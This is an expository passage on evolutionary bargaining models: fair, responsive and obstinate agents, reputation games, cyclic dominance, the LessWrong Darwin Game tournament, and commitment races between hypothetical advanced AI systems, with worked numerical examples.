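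The exception is a population in which everyone already demands everything. Everyone there earns nothing, while a few fair agents who occasionally meet each other would earn something. The fair agents spread as long as they outnumber any responsive agents, who would concede to the greedy agents and so let them earn something too.

Responsive agents also rule out many unequal arrangements. Dawid and Dermietzel note that if every agent were obstinate, any pair of demands that adds up to 1 could form an equilibrium. For example, half the population could demand 0.75 and the other half 0.25, with each earning 0.375. A responsive newcomer would get 0.25 against the first group and 0.75 against the second. It would average 0.5, more than either group earns, and so break up the arrangement.

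### A stable split with unstable shares

Ellingsen concluded that the equal split is the only stable outcome when the size of the sum is certain. But the population that produces it is only neutrally stable. A responsive agent among fair ones earns 0.5, as they do. It also earns 0.5 against another responsive agent, the same as a fair agent would. The responsive agent therefore ties with fair agents on both parts of the test for an evolutionarily stable strategy, so selection does not remove it.

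The division of the sum is therefore stable, but the proportions of the two types can drift. An observer would see the same behaviour in a population that is 90% fair as in one that is 55% fair. Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, found something similar among agents who respond to samples of past demands. A state can be stable in that model only if everyone acts as if hardwired to make the same demand.

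Drift matters because it can carry the population past the threshold where greedy agents can invade. At 40% fair and 60% responsive, a newcomer who demands everything earns 0.6 while the residents earn 0.5, and its descendants keep that proportional lead however common they become. Mistakes also push the population towards the threshold, because responsive agents do slightly better than fair ones when an opponent makes the wrong demand. If the opponent mistakenly demands 0.9, a responsive agent gets 0.1 and a fair one gets nothing. If the opponent demands only 0.4, a responsive agent gets 0.6 and a fair one gets 0.55. In Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, the equal split broke down repeatedly.

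Even without mistakes, the outcome depends on the population's starting mix. Dawid and Dermietzel describe simulations by Jeffrey Carpenter with 1,000 agents and no mutation, which closely followed the replicator equation in most cases. These reached a stable equal split only if enough agents were fair at the start. Ellingsen's "unique outcome" is the only stable one, which doesn't mean that every population reaches it.

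### When the size of the sum is uncertain

Ellingsen's second result is much less favorable to fairness. In sufficiently noisy environments, greedy obstinate agents persist alongside responsive ones, and some bargains fail. The working-paper version (Ellingsen 1995) describes this as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility, in which "flexibility attracts greediness".

For example, suppose the sum is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, so it still averages 1. Obstinate agents commit to a fixed amount before they know the sum. Responsive agents see the sum and the opponent's demand before they choose.

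Two agents committed to 0.5, the fair amount on average, ask for 1.0 between them. When the sum is 0.8, they get nothing, and when it is 1.2, they get 0.6 each, so they average 0.3. A responsive agent who meets a committed one gets 0.3 from the small sum and 0.7 from the large one, an average of 0.5. Responsive agents therefore take over, because they can settle for less when there is less to share.

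Greedy agents now have many responsive opponents. Their most profitable demand against these opponents is 0.8, which a responsive agent can always meet. A demand of 1.2 succeeds only half the time, so it averages 0.6. Greedy agents earn 0.8 from each responsive agent and nothing from each other. Responsive agents average 0.2 from a greedy opponent and 0.5 from one another. The two types earn the same when 60% of the population is greedy, and no other fixed demand does better in that mix.

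Everyone then earns 0.32. More than a third of all meetings are between two greedy agents and end without a deal. The fair agents who would have kept the greedy ones out are gone, because under the uncertainty their own commitment reduced their earnings too much.

The starting point matters here too. The same two sums also support a milder mix, in which half the population demands 0.6 and half is responsive. Everyone in that mix earns 0.45, while a newcomer who demands 0.8 earns 0.4.

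Agents committed to half of whatever the sum turned out to be would always agree with each other. If they made up more than 37.5% of a population and the rest were responsive, a demand of 0.8 would not be worth making. So uncertainty about the sum undermines commitment to a fixed amount, but commitment to a proportion can still work if the agents can see the sum in time.

### Stubbornness that the opponent has to infer

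Ellingsen's responsive agents know at once whom they are facing. In most bargaining, a player can't be sure whether an opponent who says she will never accept less than three quarters means it. Abreu and Gul (2000) model this uncertainty in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Each player is probably rational, but has a small probability of being an obstinate type who makes one fixed demand and never accepts less. A rational player can imitate an obstinate one for as long as she likes.

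If the demands don't fit together, the two players wait for each other to give in. Both would rather have their money sooner, so waiting hurts. Suppose each demands 0.75 and each discounts the future at rate r. By giving in now, a player gets 0.25. Delay reduces the value of that 0.25 at rate r, and what she stands to gain by waiting is the extra 0.5 if the other gives in first. She is indifferent when the other player gives in at rate

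r × 0.25 / 0.5 = r/2

In equilibrium both players give in at exactly this rate. The longer neither concedes, the more each believes the other is obstinate, and by the time each is certain, all the rational players have conceded. If r is 10% a day and each player has a 10% chance of being obstinate, this takes about 46 days. A rational player expects only 0.25, since giving in at the start would be worth the same to her.

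A fair demand is a strong position in this contest. Suppose one player demands 0.5, the other demands 0.75, and each is thought to have a 1% chance of being obstinate. The greedy player could get a sure half by giving in, so he will wait only if the fair player concedes at rate 2r. The greedy player needs to concede only at rate r. The faster a player is expected to concede, the sooner holding out makes him look obstinate, so the fair player's reputation grows faster. Abreu and Gul show that both reputations must reach certainty at the same time, which requires the greedy player to give in immediately with a probability of 90%.

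This probability gets closer to 1 as obstinate types become rarer. Abreu and Gul proved that with enough different obstinate types to imitate, delay disappears as obstinacy becomes very rare, and the players divide the sum in inverse proportion to their impatience. Two equally patient players get half each, and a player who is twice as impatient as the other gets a third.

### When rational play has a cost

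Abreu and Gul assumed that some players are obstinate. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, asked why selection would leave any in the population. They added only the assumption that something is deducted from rational players' payoffs for their more sophisticated behaviour. However small the deduction, an evolutionarily stable population must include obstinate players.

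In a population of rational players who split every sum equally, an obstinate newcomer who always demands half makes the same bargains without the cost of rationality, so it spreads. Once everyone always demands half, everyone earns 0.5. If rationality costs 0.01 per bargain, a rational newcomer then earns 0.49 and a greedy obstinate one earns nothing. The cost therefore prevents the drift toward responsive play that threatened Ellingsen's equal split.

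Other outcomes are also possible. In a 2001 version of the paper, Abreu and Sethi reported that stable populations range from those that agree immediately to those that waste the entire surplus. A simplified version of Abreu and Gul's game, with simultaneous demands and a cost of 0.01, produces an outcome near the middle of that range.

Suppose some obstinate agents are greedy and demand 0.75, while others are meek and demand 0.25. Rational agents also demand 0.75, so an opponent can't tell them from the greedy ones. When two demands of 0.75 meet, each player waits for the other to give in, as described above. A rational agent expects 0.25 from this, less the cost of 0.01. Before that cost, a greedy agent expects 0.25 × (1 − z³), where z is the chance that a player who demands 0.75 is obstinate. This is slightly less than 0.25 because a greedy agent can never give in, even to another obstinate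 agent.

The meek agents survive because they give in at once, without first working out that they should. They get 0.25 from anyone who demands 0.75, and 0.5 from each other. All three types earn 0.26 when the population is 4% meek, 33% greedy and 63% rational. If any type becomes slightly more common than this, selection returns it to its earlier share.

Changing the greedy demand, and the meek demand with it, produces the rest of the range:

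| Greedy demand | Meek | Greedy | Rational | Everyone earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 50% | 3% | 47% | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 8% | 82% | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 4% | 33% | 63% | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 2% | 90% | 8% | 0.06 |

Obstinate agents, counting meek and greedy together, are most common at the top and bottom of the table. This agrees with Abreu and Sethi's finding that obstinate agents are most common when players waste almost none or almost all of the surplus.

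Fair agents can't spread through the population in the third row if they arrive in small numbers. At first, opponents believe a newcomer who always demands half. Rational agents notice that this demand works and start making it themselves, until opponents have little reason to give in to it. The rational imitators can still concede, but the fair newcomer can't, so it earns about 0.24 while the residents earn 0.26. Fair obstinacy did so well in the earlier contest because both demands were equally likely to be sincere, an advantage that a rare newcomer doesn't have.

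So an all-fair population can keep out greedy agents, but at the same cost of reasoning, a population with many greedy agents can also keep out fair ones. The second outcome is still possible when the cost is lower. At 0.0001 per bargain, the greedy share in the third row falls from 33% to 7%, but everyone still earns only 0.25 because rational agents still imitate the greedy ones.

The cost of reasoning may be small per bargain, because an agent can use the same ability in many kinds of encounter, while a fixed demand is useful in only one. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* considers such costs across several decision contexts. It finds that agents committed to one act upset earlier predictions about which preferences survive, but that the predictions hold again once the model allows for how agents economise on complexity within and across contexts.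 If the cost per bargain were zero, Abreu and Sethi's argument that obstinate types must be present would no longer apply.

### Do people imitate stubborn bargainers?

The reputational models depend on the claim that flexible people pretend to be inflexible because some others really are. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested this claim in laboratory experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model. They added obstinate types to the game, which the human subjects could imitate.

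Some subjects did imitate the obstinate types, but others opened with a demand that gave those types what they wanted, much as the meek agents do in the worked case. The experiment didn't select among strategies over generations, so it can't show that these people would persist for the same reason as the meek agents. But it suggests that the combination of greedy demands and ready acceptance isn't just a product of the algebra.

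The theory's quantitative predictions were less accurate. Subjects made aggressive demands more often and stayed in conflicts longer than it predicted. Embrey and colleagues conclude that the model is most useful where the source of obstinate play is well established. This was true in their laboratory because the experimenters introduced the obstinate types themselves. In an ordinary negotiation, people may disagree about which demands an obstinate person would make, and then there is no obvious demand to imitate.

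### Stubborn agents who choose what to demand

In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2022) objects to another part of Abreu and Gul's model, the assumption that obstinate types are born with their demands. In her model, they choose their demands knowing that they will be unable to back down. The rest of the model is nearly the same, but the prediction no longer holds. When obstinate types are rare, almost any amount of delay can occur in equilibrium, and the players can lose any part of the surplus to it.

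In Abreu and Gul's model, if some obstinate types always demand half, there is always some chance that a player who demands half will not back down. If obstinate players choose their demands instead, that chance depends on what people expect them to choose. Suppose a player asks for half where 0.75 is usual, and her opponent takes this as a sign that she is flexible. He waits, she gives in, and she gets 0.25, no more than a rational player would have expected from demanding 0.75. If people believe that only flexible players ask for half, that is enough to stop anyone from asking for it. Other beliefs would make the same demand profitable, which is why so many outcomes are possible.

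In some of Sanktjohanser's equilibria, obstinate players give themselves away by demanding less than rational ones. They ask for less because two obstinate players with incompatible demands get nothing. In other equilibria, both types make the same demands. High demands lead to long waits, so the loss from being unable to concede comes far in the future and matters less. If 10% of players are obstinate and everyone demands 0.6, an obstinate player loses about 0.013 this way. If everyone demands 0.75, the loss is 0.00025.

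Which model is appropriate depends on where the commitment comes from. Sanktjohanser illustrates her model with a political leader who privately knows that voters would punish her for backing down, and who chooses her public demand accordingly. For Abreu and Gul's model, she suggests an employee sent by a manager to deliver a demand the employee has no authority to change. An agent that inherits a fixed demand is like the employee, and selection can act on such demands in the way Abreu and Sethi describe. A causal agent that foresees a negotiation and binds itself beforehand is closer to the leader. It may prefer to bind itself to a fair share, but whether that restrains a greedy opponent depends on what opponents believe about those who ask for half.

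## When does the population cycle instead of settling?

Almost every population so far has ended with one type in control or with a steady mix. Committed, causal and evidential agents never went round in a circle at the bridge, because committed agents can coexist with either of the others and one of those two displaces the other. A population can keep moving if each of three types beats one of the others and loses to the third. This arrangement is called **cyclic dominance**, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. In this version a win is worth 1, a loss −k and a tie 0:

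| | Meets rock | Meets scissors | Meets paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 1 | −k |
| **Scissors** | −k | 0 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | −k | 0 |

When most players choose rock, paper spreads. Scissors then do well against paper, and rock does well against scissors. All three types earn the same when each is a third of the population, but whether the population ever gets there depends on k. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) uses the determinant of the payoff table, 1 − k³, to separate the cases:

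- If k is below 1, the population spirals in to the even mix.
- If k is exactly 1, it repeats the same loop forever.
- If k is above 1, it swings wider and wider, so that each type in turn comes closer to taking over.

The product of the three shares shows why. It is 1/27 at the even mix, and it falls to 0 if any type dies out. If the shares are x, y and z, the replicator equation makes this product grow at the rate

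(1 − k) × (1 − 3(xy + yz + zx))

The second factor is zero at the even mix and positive everywhere else, so the sign depends only on k. When k is 1, the product never changes, as *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026) also notes. If the wins and losses differ from pair to pair, the same test works with the product of the three wins and the product of the three losses, and the population spirals in if the product of the wins is larger.

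The ordinary game, where k is 1, has no evolutionarily stable strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that choosing at random earns 0 against rock, which is also what rock earns against itself, so random play fails the second part of the stability test. In a finite population, the endless cycle doesn't last either, because chance gradually pushes it outward until one type dies out.

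Whether the population cycles also depends on how agents copy each other. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) studies a rule under which only the order of the payoffs matters, not the size of the differences. It proves that this rule can also produce closed loops, and conjectures from simulations that the only other outcomes are spiralling in and swinging out. A population that spirals in under the replicator equation may behave differently under this rule, even in the same game.

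### Counterfeit badges

Topper's prisoner's dilemma can produce a cycle if some causal agents counterfeit the signal that evidential agents use to recognise each other. Suppose badge-followers wear a badge, cooperate with anyone wearing one, and defect against everyone else. Plain causal agents wear no badge and always defect. Fakers also always defect, but wear a counterfeit badge that reduces their payoff by 1 in every meeting.

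| | Meets plain causal | Meets badge-follower | Meets faker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain causal** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Badge-follower** | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| **Faker** | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Badge-followers spread among plain causal agents because they get 7 from each other. Fakers then spread among badge-followers because they get 9 from them. Once nearly everyone is a faker, a fake badge is no longer worth having, and plain causal agents take over again.

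All three types earn 4 when badge-followers and fakers each make up a sixth of the population, but the population does not return to that mix after a disturbance. The test compares what each type earns against another with what that other type earns against itself. The first badge-follower among plain causal agents gains nothing because it has nobody to cooperate with, so the three gains are 0, 2 and 1, and their product is 0. The losses are 3, 2 and 1, and their product is 6. Because the product of the gains is smaller, the swings get wider, and in a finite population they stop when one of the types dies out.

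The population cycles here because badge-followers obey a fixed rule. Evidential agents who knew each type's share of the population would stop cooperating with badge-wearers whenever fewer than half of the badges were genuine. Fakers would then give up 1 per meeting and get nothing in return, so their share would fall until most badges were genuine again. If evidential agents adjust quickly, the population stays close to equal numbers of evidential agents and fakers instead of cycling, and everyone earns about 4, as they would in an all-causal population.

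### How an equal split breaks down

Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents who met in random pairs to divide a sum of 1. The agents could use eleven obstinate strategies, which demanded 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, or one responsive strategy. If two demands left something over, both agents' amounts were scaled up in proportion. Each agent started with a random strategy and occasionally copied another agent's. After copying, it had a 1% chance of switching to a random strategy. Each run lasted 50,000 periods.

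Without the responsive strategy, nearly everyone soon demanded half, and this lasted for the rest of the run. It happened however strongly agents favoured high earners when copying, even though many pairs of unequal demands were also equilibria.

Adding the responsive strategy made the equal split much less secure. In one run, all agents updated every 50 periods, and each was more likely to copy agents with higher average payoffs.

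For most of the first 20,000 periods, nearly all agents were fair, meaning they always demanded half. A few responsive agents appeared by mutation and later became common, helped by a short-lived group of agents who demanded only 0.2. A responsive agent gets 0.8 from such an opponent, while a fair agent gets 0.71. The rest of the spread was due to chance, and bargains still ended in equal splits.

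Around period 23,000, mutation produced a few agents who demanded everything. They got the whole sum from every responsive agent they met, so they spread quickly and wiped out both the responsive and the fair agents. That left nobody who would agree to their demands, and the average payoff fell almost to zero.

Some agents then began demanding more than half, and others demanded exactly what was left. Responsive agents do better than either group in this mix, so they returned. Suppose 60% of agents demand 0.8 and responsive agents have replaced the 40% who demanded 0.2. An agent who demands everything can then earn 0.4 while everyone else earns 0.32, and agreement breaks down again.

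This went on until a population of fair agents emerged from one of the breakdowns. The disruption had lasted almost 10,000 periods, and the equal split then survived until the end of the run. Other runs differed in the number and length of their breakdowns, but they showed the same alternation between the equal split and widespread disagreement.

### Stronger selection and the timing of updates

In most of their runs, Dawid and Dermietzel used a different copying rule, in which an updating agent looked at a random group of agents and copied the one with the highest average payoff. They interpret the group's size as the amount of information an agent has about how others are doing. A larger group means stronger selection. With a group of 100, every updating agent copies the best earner in the population.

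In an example run with this strongest form of selection, the equal split broke down more often, but it also came back much sooner. Two mutations can be enough to end it, one to the responsive strategy and one to a demand below half. If these two agents meet, the responsive one may have the highest average payoff, and then everyone copies it. With 50 periods between updates, they have about a 40% chance of meeting before the next update. Greedy agents can easily invade a population of responsive ones. But populations where everyone makes the same demand are also very unstable unless the demand is half, so the population moves quickly from one demand to another until it reaches the equal split.

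The researchers ran each combination of settings 20 times and measured how far demands were from one half on average:

| When agents update | Best of 5 | Best of 30 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together, every 50 periods | 0.219 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| All together, every 5 periods | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| Separately, every 50 periods on average | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| Separately, every 5 periods on average | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.041 |

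Stronger selection brought demands closer to one half in every comparison except one, in the third row, where the difference was not statistically significant. In the first row, the average payoff was 0.297 under weak selection (groups of 5) and 0.46 under strong selection (groups of 100). Agents average 0.5 when they reach agreement, so about 41% of bargains failed under weak selection and 8% under strong selection.

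The reverse can happen when a population has to search for a good solution, because copying too quickly can make it settle on a poor one. Here the agents mainly need to coordinate on a demand. Dawid and Dermietzel accept that strong selection might do worse if there were many more demands to try.

Frequent updates helped in most settings, since agents could abandon a bad strategy sooner. They did not help when everyone updated together and copied the best earner, because after only five bargains that agent might just have been lucky in its opponents. When agents update separately, only those who update during a lucky streak copy the lucky agent. Even so, separate updating was better in some settings and worse in others.

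### Drift followed by collapse

Selection alone can't make the population cycle, although the breakdown in the detailed run looks like rock-paper-scissors. In a population of only fair agents, responsive agents and greedy agents who demand everything, the fair and responsive agents always earn the same, so the ratio between them never changes under the replicator equation. Depending on that ratio, the greedy agents either take over for good or die out, and neither outcome leads back to the other.

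Mutation and chance supply the missing steps. Mutants favour responsive agents in the same way as mistaken demands do, but only slightly. If 1% of opponents are mutants, spread evenly over the twelve strategies, a responsive agent earns about 0.001 more per bargain than a fair one. Among 100 agents, luck in who gets copied matters more than this advantage, which helps explain why the equal split lasted for such different lengths of time. A larger population would reduce the effect of luck, but the equal split would still not be safe, because responsive agents would keep their small advantage for as long as mutation continued.

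Carpenter's *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining* (2002) compares simulations with numerical predictions for three versions of a bargaining model in which these disturbances are mostly absent. In one version agents randomly experimented with different demands, in another they met similar agents more often than by chance, and the third allowed more sophisticated strategies. The simulations usually reached the predicted equilibria, although the exact shares often differed from the predictions.

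In Carpenter's mutation-free runs with Ellingsen's strategies, each strategy's share in the next period was proportional to its average payoff. Copying therefore involved no chance, and a strategy that died out could not return. These runs settled, but they are weak evidence about whether the equal split would survive a steady supply of new strategies.

### The Darwin Game

Bargaining programs can also compete without settling into a mix or cycling. *The Darwin Game* (2020) describes a tournament on the forum LessWrong in which each program started with 100 copies. The organiser added some deliberately simple programs. In every round, the copies met in random pairs for at least 100 turns. On each turn, both programs demanded a whole number from 0 to 5. If the demands added up to 5 or less, each program got what it demanded, and otherwise neither got anything. Each program's share of all the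 points became its share of the population in the next round, and there was no mutation.

In the official run, a program called MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds. EarlyBirdMimicBot overtook it during the next 20, and by round 1,208 all the other programs were extinct. The programs followed strategies their authors wrote, so the result doesn't compare decision theories.

EarlyBirdMimicBot's author planned for it to exploit the simple programs early, cooperate with any willing program, and sometimes give way to aggressive ones. Later it would become harder to exploit, and the author hoped that its early lead would grow. It could simulate an opponent to find the most profitable replies, but the author admits in the closing post of *The Darwin Game* that it did this only with PasswordBots, which other people had entered at the author's request. A PasswordBot began by demanding 3, but if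 its opponent's first two demands were both 2, it settled for 2 and let EarlyBirdMimicBot take 3 on every later turn.

The simple programs could not provide this income for long. *The Darwin Game* lists eleven programs that died out between rounds 10 and 20 of an earlier, unofficial run, and the organiser had supplied nine of them. One of these always demanded 3, so it was a committed agent asking for 60% of the total.

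That program died out even though its copies never clashed. The rules automatically gave two copies of the same program 2.5 points each per turn, the most they could both get. At the bridge, committed agents stop spreading because they meet each other more often as they become common, but the tournament removed this limit for every program.

Because of this rule, a small early lead could decide the outcome. The runner-up started by demanding 2 and then used coin flips to find an agreement where the two programs took turns demanding 2 and 3. Two different programs that both did this would average about 2.48 points from each other over 100 turns, compared with 2.5 from their own copies. If one had 60% of the population and the other 40%, they would average 2.492 and 2.488, so the more common program would grow, but slowly. One contestant also said that once everyone cooperates, the program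 with the largest share of the population wins.

The rule also prevented a stable three-way mix. Suppose three programs beat each other in a circle, with the winner getting 3 points per turn and the loser 2. Copies of the same program get 2.5 each, so a win gains 0.5 points, a loss loses 0.5, and k is 1. The gain from a win can't exceed the drop from a loss, because two programs never get more than 5 points between them. Under continuous change, the population would at best repeat the same cycle. With one update per round, even that cycle slowly widens until a program dies out.

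The official result came after two faulty runs. In the first, according to *The Mutant Game*, the software showed programs their own last move as if it were the opponent's, and always gave the round number as 0. A group of allied programs won that run. In the second, according to *The Darwin Game*, the organiser mistakenly disqualified a program called AbstractSpyTreeBot.

Even after the faults were fixed, there was only one valid run, with random pairings and some programs that made random choices. Before the tournament, one contestant had tested eight programs for 160 rounds, and EarlyBirdMimicBot and two others finished with roughly equal shares of the population. Programs that cooperate fully with each other get the same score, so selection doesn't favor one over another. EarlyBirdMimicBot's victory therefore depended on which other programs survived, and a different set of entrants could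 have left several winners.

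## Can committed agents avoid clashing with one another?

In the Darwin Game, copies of the same program never clashed, because the rules divided the points for them. Two committed agents who meet at the bridge have no such rule and get −2 each. In the forum post *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents' ability to foresee such a clash can make it more likely.

His argument is about agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how a situation came about. They give in to credible threats and make threats when the victim is likely to give in, so at the bridge they act like causal agents. If one of them commits and the other finds out before committing, the first gets its way. Each therefore wants to commit as early as it can. Two agents that know nothing of each other can both commit early and discover only when they meet that their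 commitments conflict.

Kokotajlo worries mainly about advanced AI systems, which could bind themselves by rewriting their own code. In his example, two such systems resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they disagree slightly about what bullying is. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, where each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

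Suppose two systems are dividing 10 units, and the first system's utility is the amount it receives while the second's is the square root of the amount it receives. The Nash solution gives the first system 6.67 units and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 6.18. If each system demands its share under the solution that favours it, their demands exceed the 10 units by about half a unit. In Kokotajlo's example, a disagreement of this kind ends in all-out war.

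Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems that foresee this may commit before they are wise enough to do it well, because each gains individually by committing sooner, although they would all gain by learning more first.

This kind of race also lacks the feedback that selection provides. At the bridge, the committed share stops growing at 60% because committed agents earn less as they become more common. Agents that all commit permanently at the same time can't adjust this way. If each expects half of the others to be committed, committing seems to be worth 1 and staying causal 0.5, so they all commit and each gets −2.

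How tempting it is for an agent to commit depends on the opponents it expects. Kokotajlo has since added that bullying is attractive to an agent that is confident others will give in, but not to one that expects many of them to resist exploitation. A population model can test this claim because it concerns how common resisting agents are.

### Refusing some of the time

A common answer to commitment races is to make fair demands and refuse unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy and names Yudkowsky as one of its advocates.

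Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units, an equal split is fair, and one agent has committed to demanding 6. The other accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The greedy agent then gets just under 5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for 5, however early it committed. The other agent still gets about 3.3 on average, whereas it would get nothing if it always refused.

Suppose a population contains refusers, who follow this policy and accept a demand for 6 with probability 0.8, and yielders, who always accept it. Members of this population split equally among themselves and earn 5. A greedy newcomer who demands 6 averages 4.8 from refusers and gets 6 from yielders, so it can spread once yielders exceed one sixth of the population. If refusers never accept the demand, like Ellingsen's fair agents, the threshold rises to five sixths.

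Larger demands are harder to keep out. In this table, refusers accept larger demands less often, so that a greedy agent always averages 4.8 from them. The last column repeats the earlier thresholds for agents who never accept, for comparison.

| Greedy demand | Refusers accept | Refusers average | Yielders needed for greed to spread | Yielders needed if refusers never accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
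| 6 | 80% | 3.2 | 17% | 83% |
| 7.5 | 64% | 1.6 | 7% | 67% |
| 9 | 53% | 0.53 | 5% | 56% |

Refusers limit what a greedy agent can get from them, but yielders give it everything it asks for, so a few yielders are enough to make a very greedy demand profitable. Kokotajlo's claim holds in this population, but nearly all of its members have to be agents who refuse only as often as the Fair Policy requires.

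Refusal is also hard to keep up. Yielders get 4 against an agent who demands 6, while refusers average 3.2 if they sometimes accept and get nothing if they never do. Yielders therefore do better than refusers wherever there are greedy agents. Without greedy agents, the two types tie, as Ellingsen's fair and responsive agents did.

Suppose 95% of the population are refusers, 5% are yielders, and mutation then turns 1% of the agents greedy. The greedy agents die out whether refusers accept 80% of the time or never accept. By then, the ratio of yielders to refusers has risen by about 5% in the first case but only 0.9% in the second. Refusers who never accept lose more in each meeting with a greedy agent, but they drive greedy agents out so quickly that they have far fewer of these meetings. Repeated invasions therefore reduce the share of refusers faster under the milder policy.

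If greedy agents do get in, the refusers die out, which leaves the earlier mix of 20% greedy agents and 80% yielders, all earning 4.8. A returning refuser would earn 4.64 if it sometimes accepted and 4 if it never did.

Someone outside the population could keep it supplied with refusers. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models bargaining between proposers and receivers, with AI agents added on one or both sides. AI receivers promoted fairness more effectively than AI proposers at every strength of selection, and under strong selection AI proposers had no effect. This fits the arithmetic above, where greed fails because of how others respond to it, and adding a few agents that make fair demands would change little.

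### Disagreeing about what is fair

DiGiovanni objects that the Fair Policy prevents conflict only under assumptions he finds implausible. One is that nearly all capable agents will adopt it, each reasoning that its own choice determines what the others choose. But agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a problem differently or notice different evidence, so their choices may not be linked.

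The other assumption is that an opponent will treat the policy as fixed and make its best reply. An agent that follows the Fair Policy refuses to adapt to its opponent's demands, but the opponent may also refuse to adapt. If the agent's commitment is a good reason for the opponent to ask for less, an opponent that has committed to a high demand can use the same argument against the agent.

DiGiovanni adds that the best way to bargain depends on the opponents, so agents that have faced different opponents may learn different policies. In the population of refusers and yielders, a newcomer who demands 6 gets 5.2 if a third of the agents yield, but only 4.8 if none do. Agents from these two populations could each have learned what works in their own population and still clash when they meet.

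Some theorists hope to solve the problem with **updateless** agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything about their situation. Such an agent can avoid a careless commitment because it can keep working out what a wiser version of itself would have chosen. But according to DiGiovanni, two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are again playing chicken with simultaneous moves. Each has reason to insist if it initially expected the other to yield, and nothing ensures that their expectations are compatible.

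DiGiovanni also considers a proposal by Yudkowsky for agents whose ideas of fairness differ. Each makes a series of offers that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, until they meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than fighting. Neither gains by starting with a larger demand. DiGiovanni imagines a friendly AI offering this procedure to an AI called Clippy. Clippy might decline because the friendly AI may demand more once it knows that disagreement will be less harmful.

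DiGiovanni doesn't expect greedy demands to be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept fair ones, but he objects to confident claims that capable agents will always avoid conflict. He also argues in the comments that selection favours agents whose observed dispositions lead others to treat them better. An unobserved commitment to fairness brings no such benefit, just as an unobserved commitment to insist gained nothing at the bridge.

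The Fair Policy makes honest disagreement less harmful. Suppose two agents are dividing 10, and one thinks an equal split is fair while the other thinks it is owed 6. If both always refuse unfair demands, they never agree. If they refuse in proportion, the first accepts a demand for 6 slightly less than five sixths of the time. The second thinks its opponent is owed 4, so it accepts a demand for 5 slightly less than four fifths of the time. Strict refusal is better at keeping out greedy agents, but it does much worse between agents who honestly disagree about what is fair.

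The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, from April 2025, goes further, arguing that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not need to hurry because it only has to commit before it simulates its opponent accurately enough to learn what the opponent has committed to. Both sides can take their time choosing a sensible demand and agree in advance to limit the damage if the demands overlap.

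In the post's example, two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each then destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each. Under this rule, each point that both demand above 50% lowers each agent's final share by three points, so demands of 60% leave them with 20% each, and demands of two thirds leave them with nothing. If one demands 70% and the other 51%, they get 28% and 9%.

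Within days, the author added a note about a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception for any opponent that had bound itself to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. The agent would do better by yielding to such opponents, and the exception couldn't have encouraged their ultimatums. But if agents make this exception, binding itself to an ultimatum again benefits any opponent that doesn't know why doing so works. The author still thinks the rule could stop small overlaps from becoming disasters.

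The flaw is more serious in an evolving population, where greedy agents inherit their demands and don't need to know anything about their opponents. All of them would qualify for the exception. An agent that makes the exception is a yielder, and yielders out-earn refusers as long as any greedy agents remain.

### Deals that bind both sides

Agents can also make their commitments conditional on each other's. DiGiovanni points out that a causal agent in the prisoner's dilemma can submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is identical and defects otherwise. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that unconditional commitments can't produce mutual cooperation in that game. Conditional ones can, but they require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

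*The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2012) models contracts as an alternative. In the model, proposers pay a small fee to ask an opponent to promise to cooperate. If the opponent refuses, the two don't play and neither gains anything from the other. An opponent that promises and then defects pays the proposer a penalty. The population also contains unconditional cooperators, who accept deals but never propose them; defectors, who refuse deals; and fake committers, who accept deals and defect anyway.

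In the main example, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. The fee is 0.05 and the penalty is 4. With 100 agents and rare mutations, the population consists entirely of proposers 77% of the time and entirely of defectors 19% of the time. Fake committers rarely take over because they get −2 from each proposer.

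Cooperators undermine the deals. They earn 1 from proposers, while proposers average 0.975 from each other because one of them pays the fee. Cooperators can therefore replace proposers by drift, and then defectors of either kind invade the cooperators. Proposers return fairly easily, since they earn more than plain defectors once they exceed about 5% of the population. For large populations, Han and colleagues' formulas imply that proposers do well in this game if the fee is below 0.4 and the penalty is above about 1.04.

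Drivers at the bridge will keep a deal even without a penalty for breaking it. Suppose a proposer gives up 0.1 of payoff to offer the other driver a coin toss for who goes first. The loser does best by yielding, because the winner will insist, so both drivers keep to the deal and average 2 before the 0.1 is subtracted. But if the other driver refuses the toss, neither can leave the encounter, so the outcome depends on what the proposer does next.

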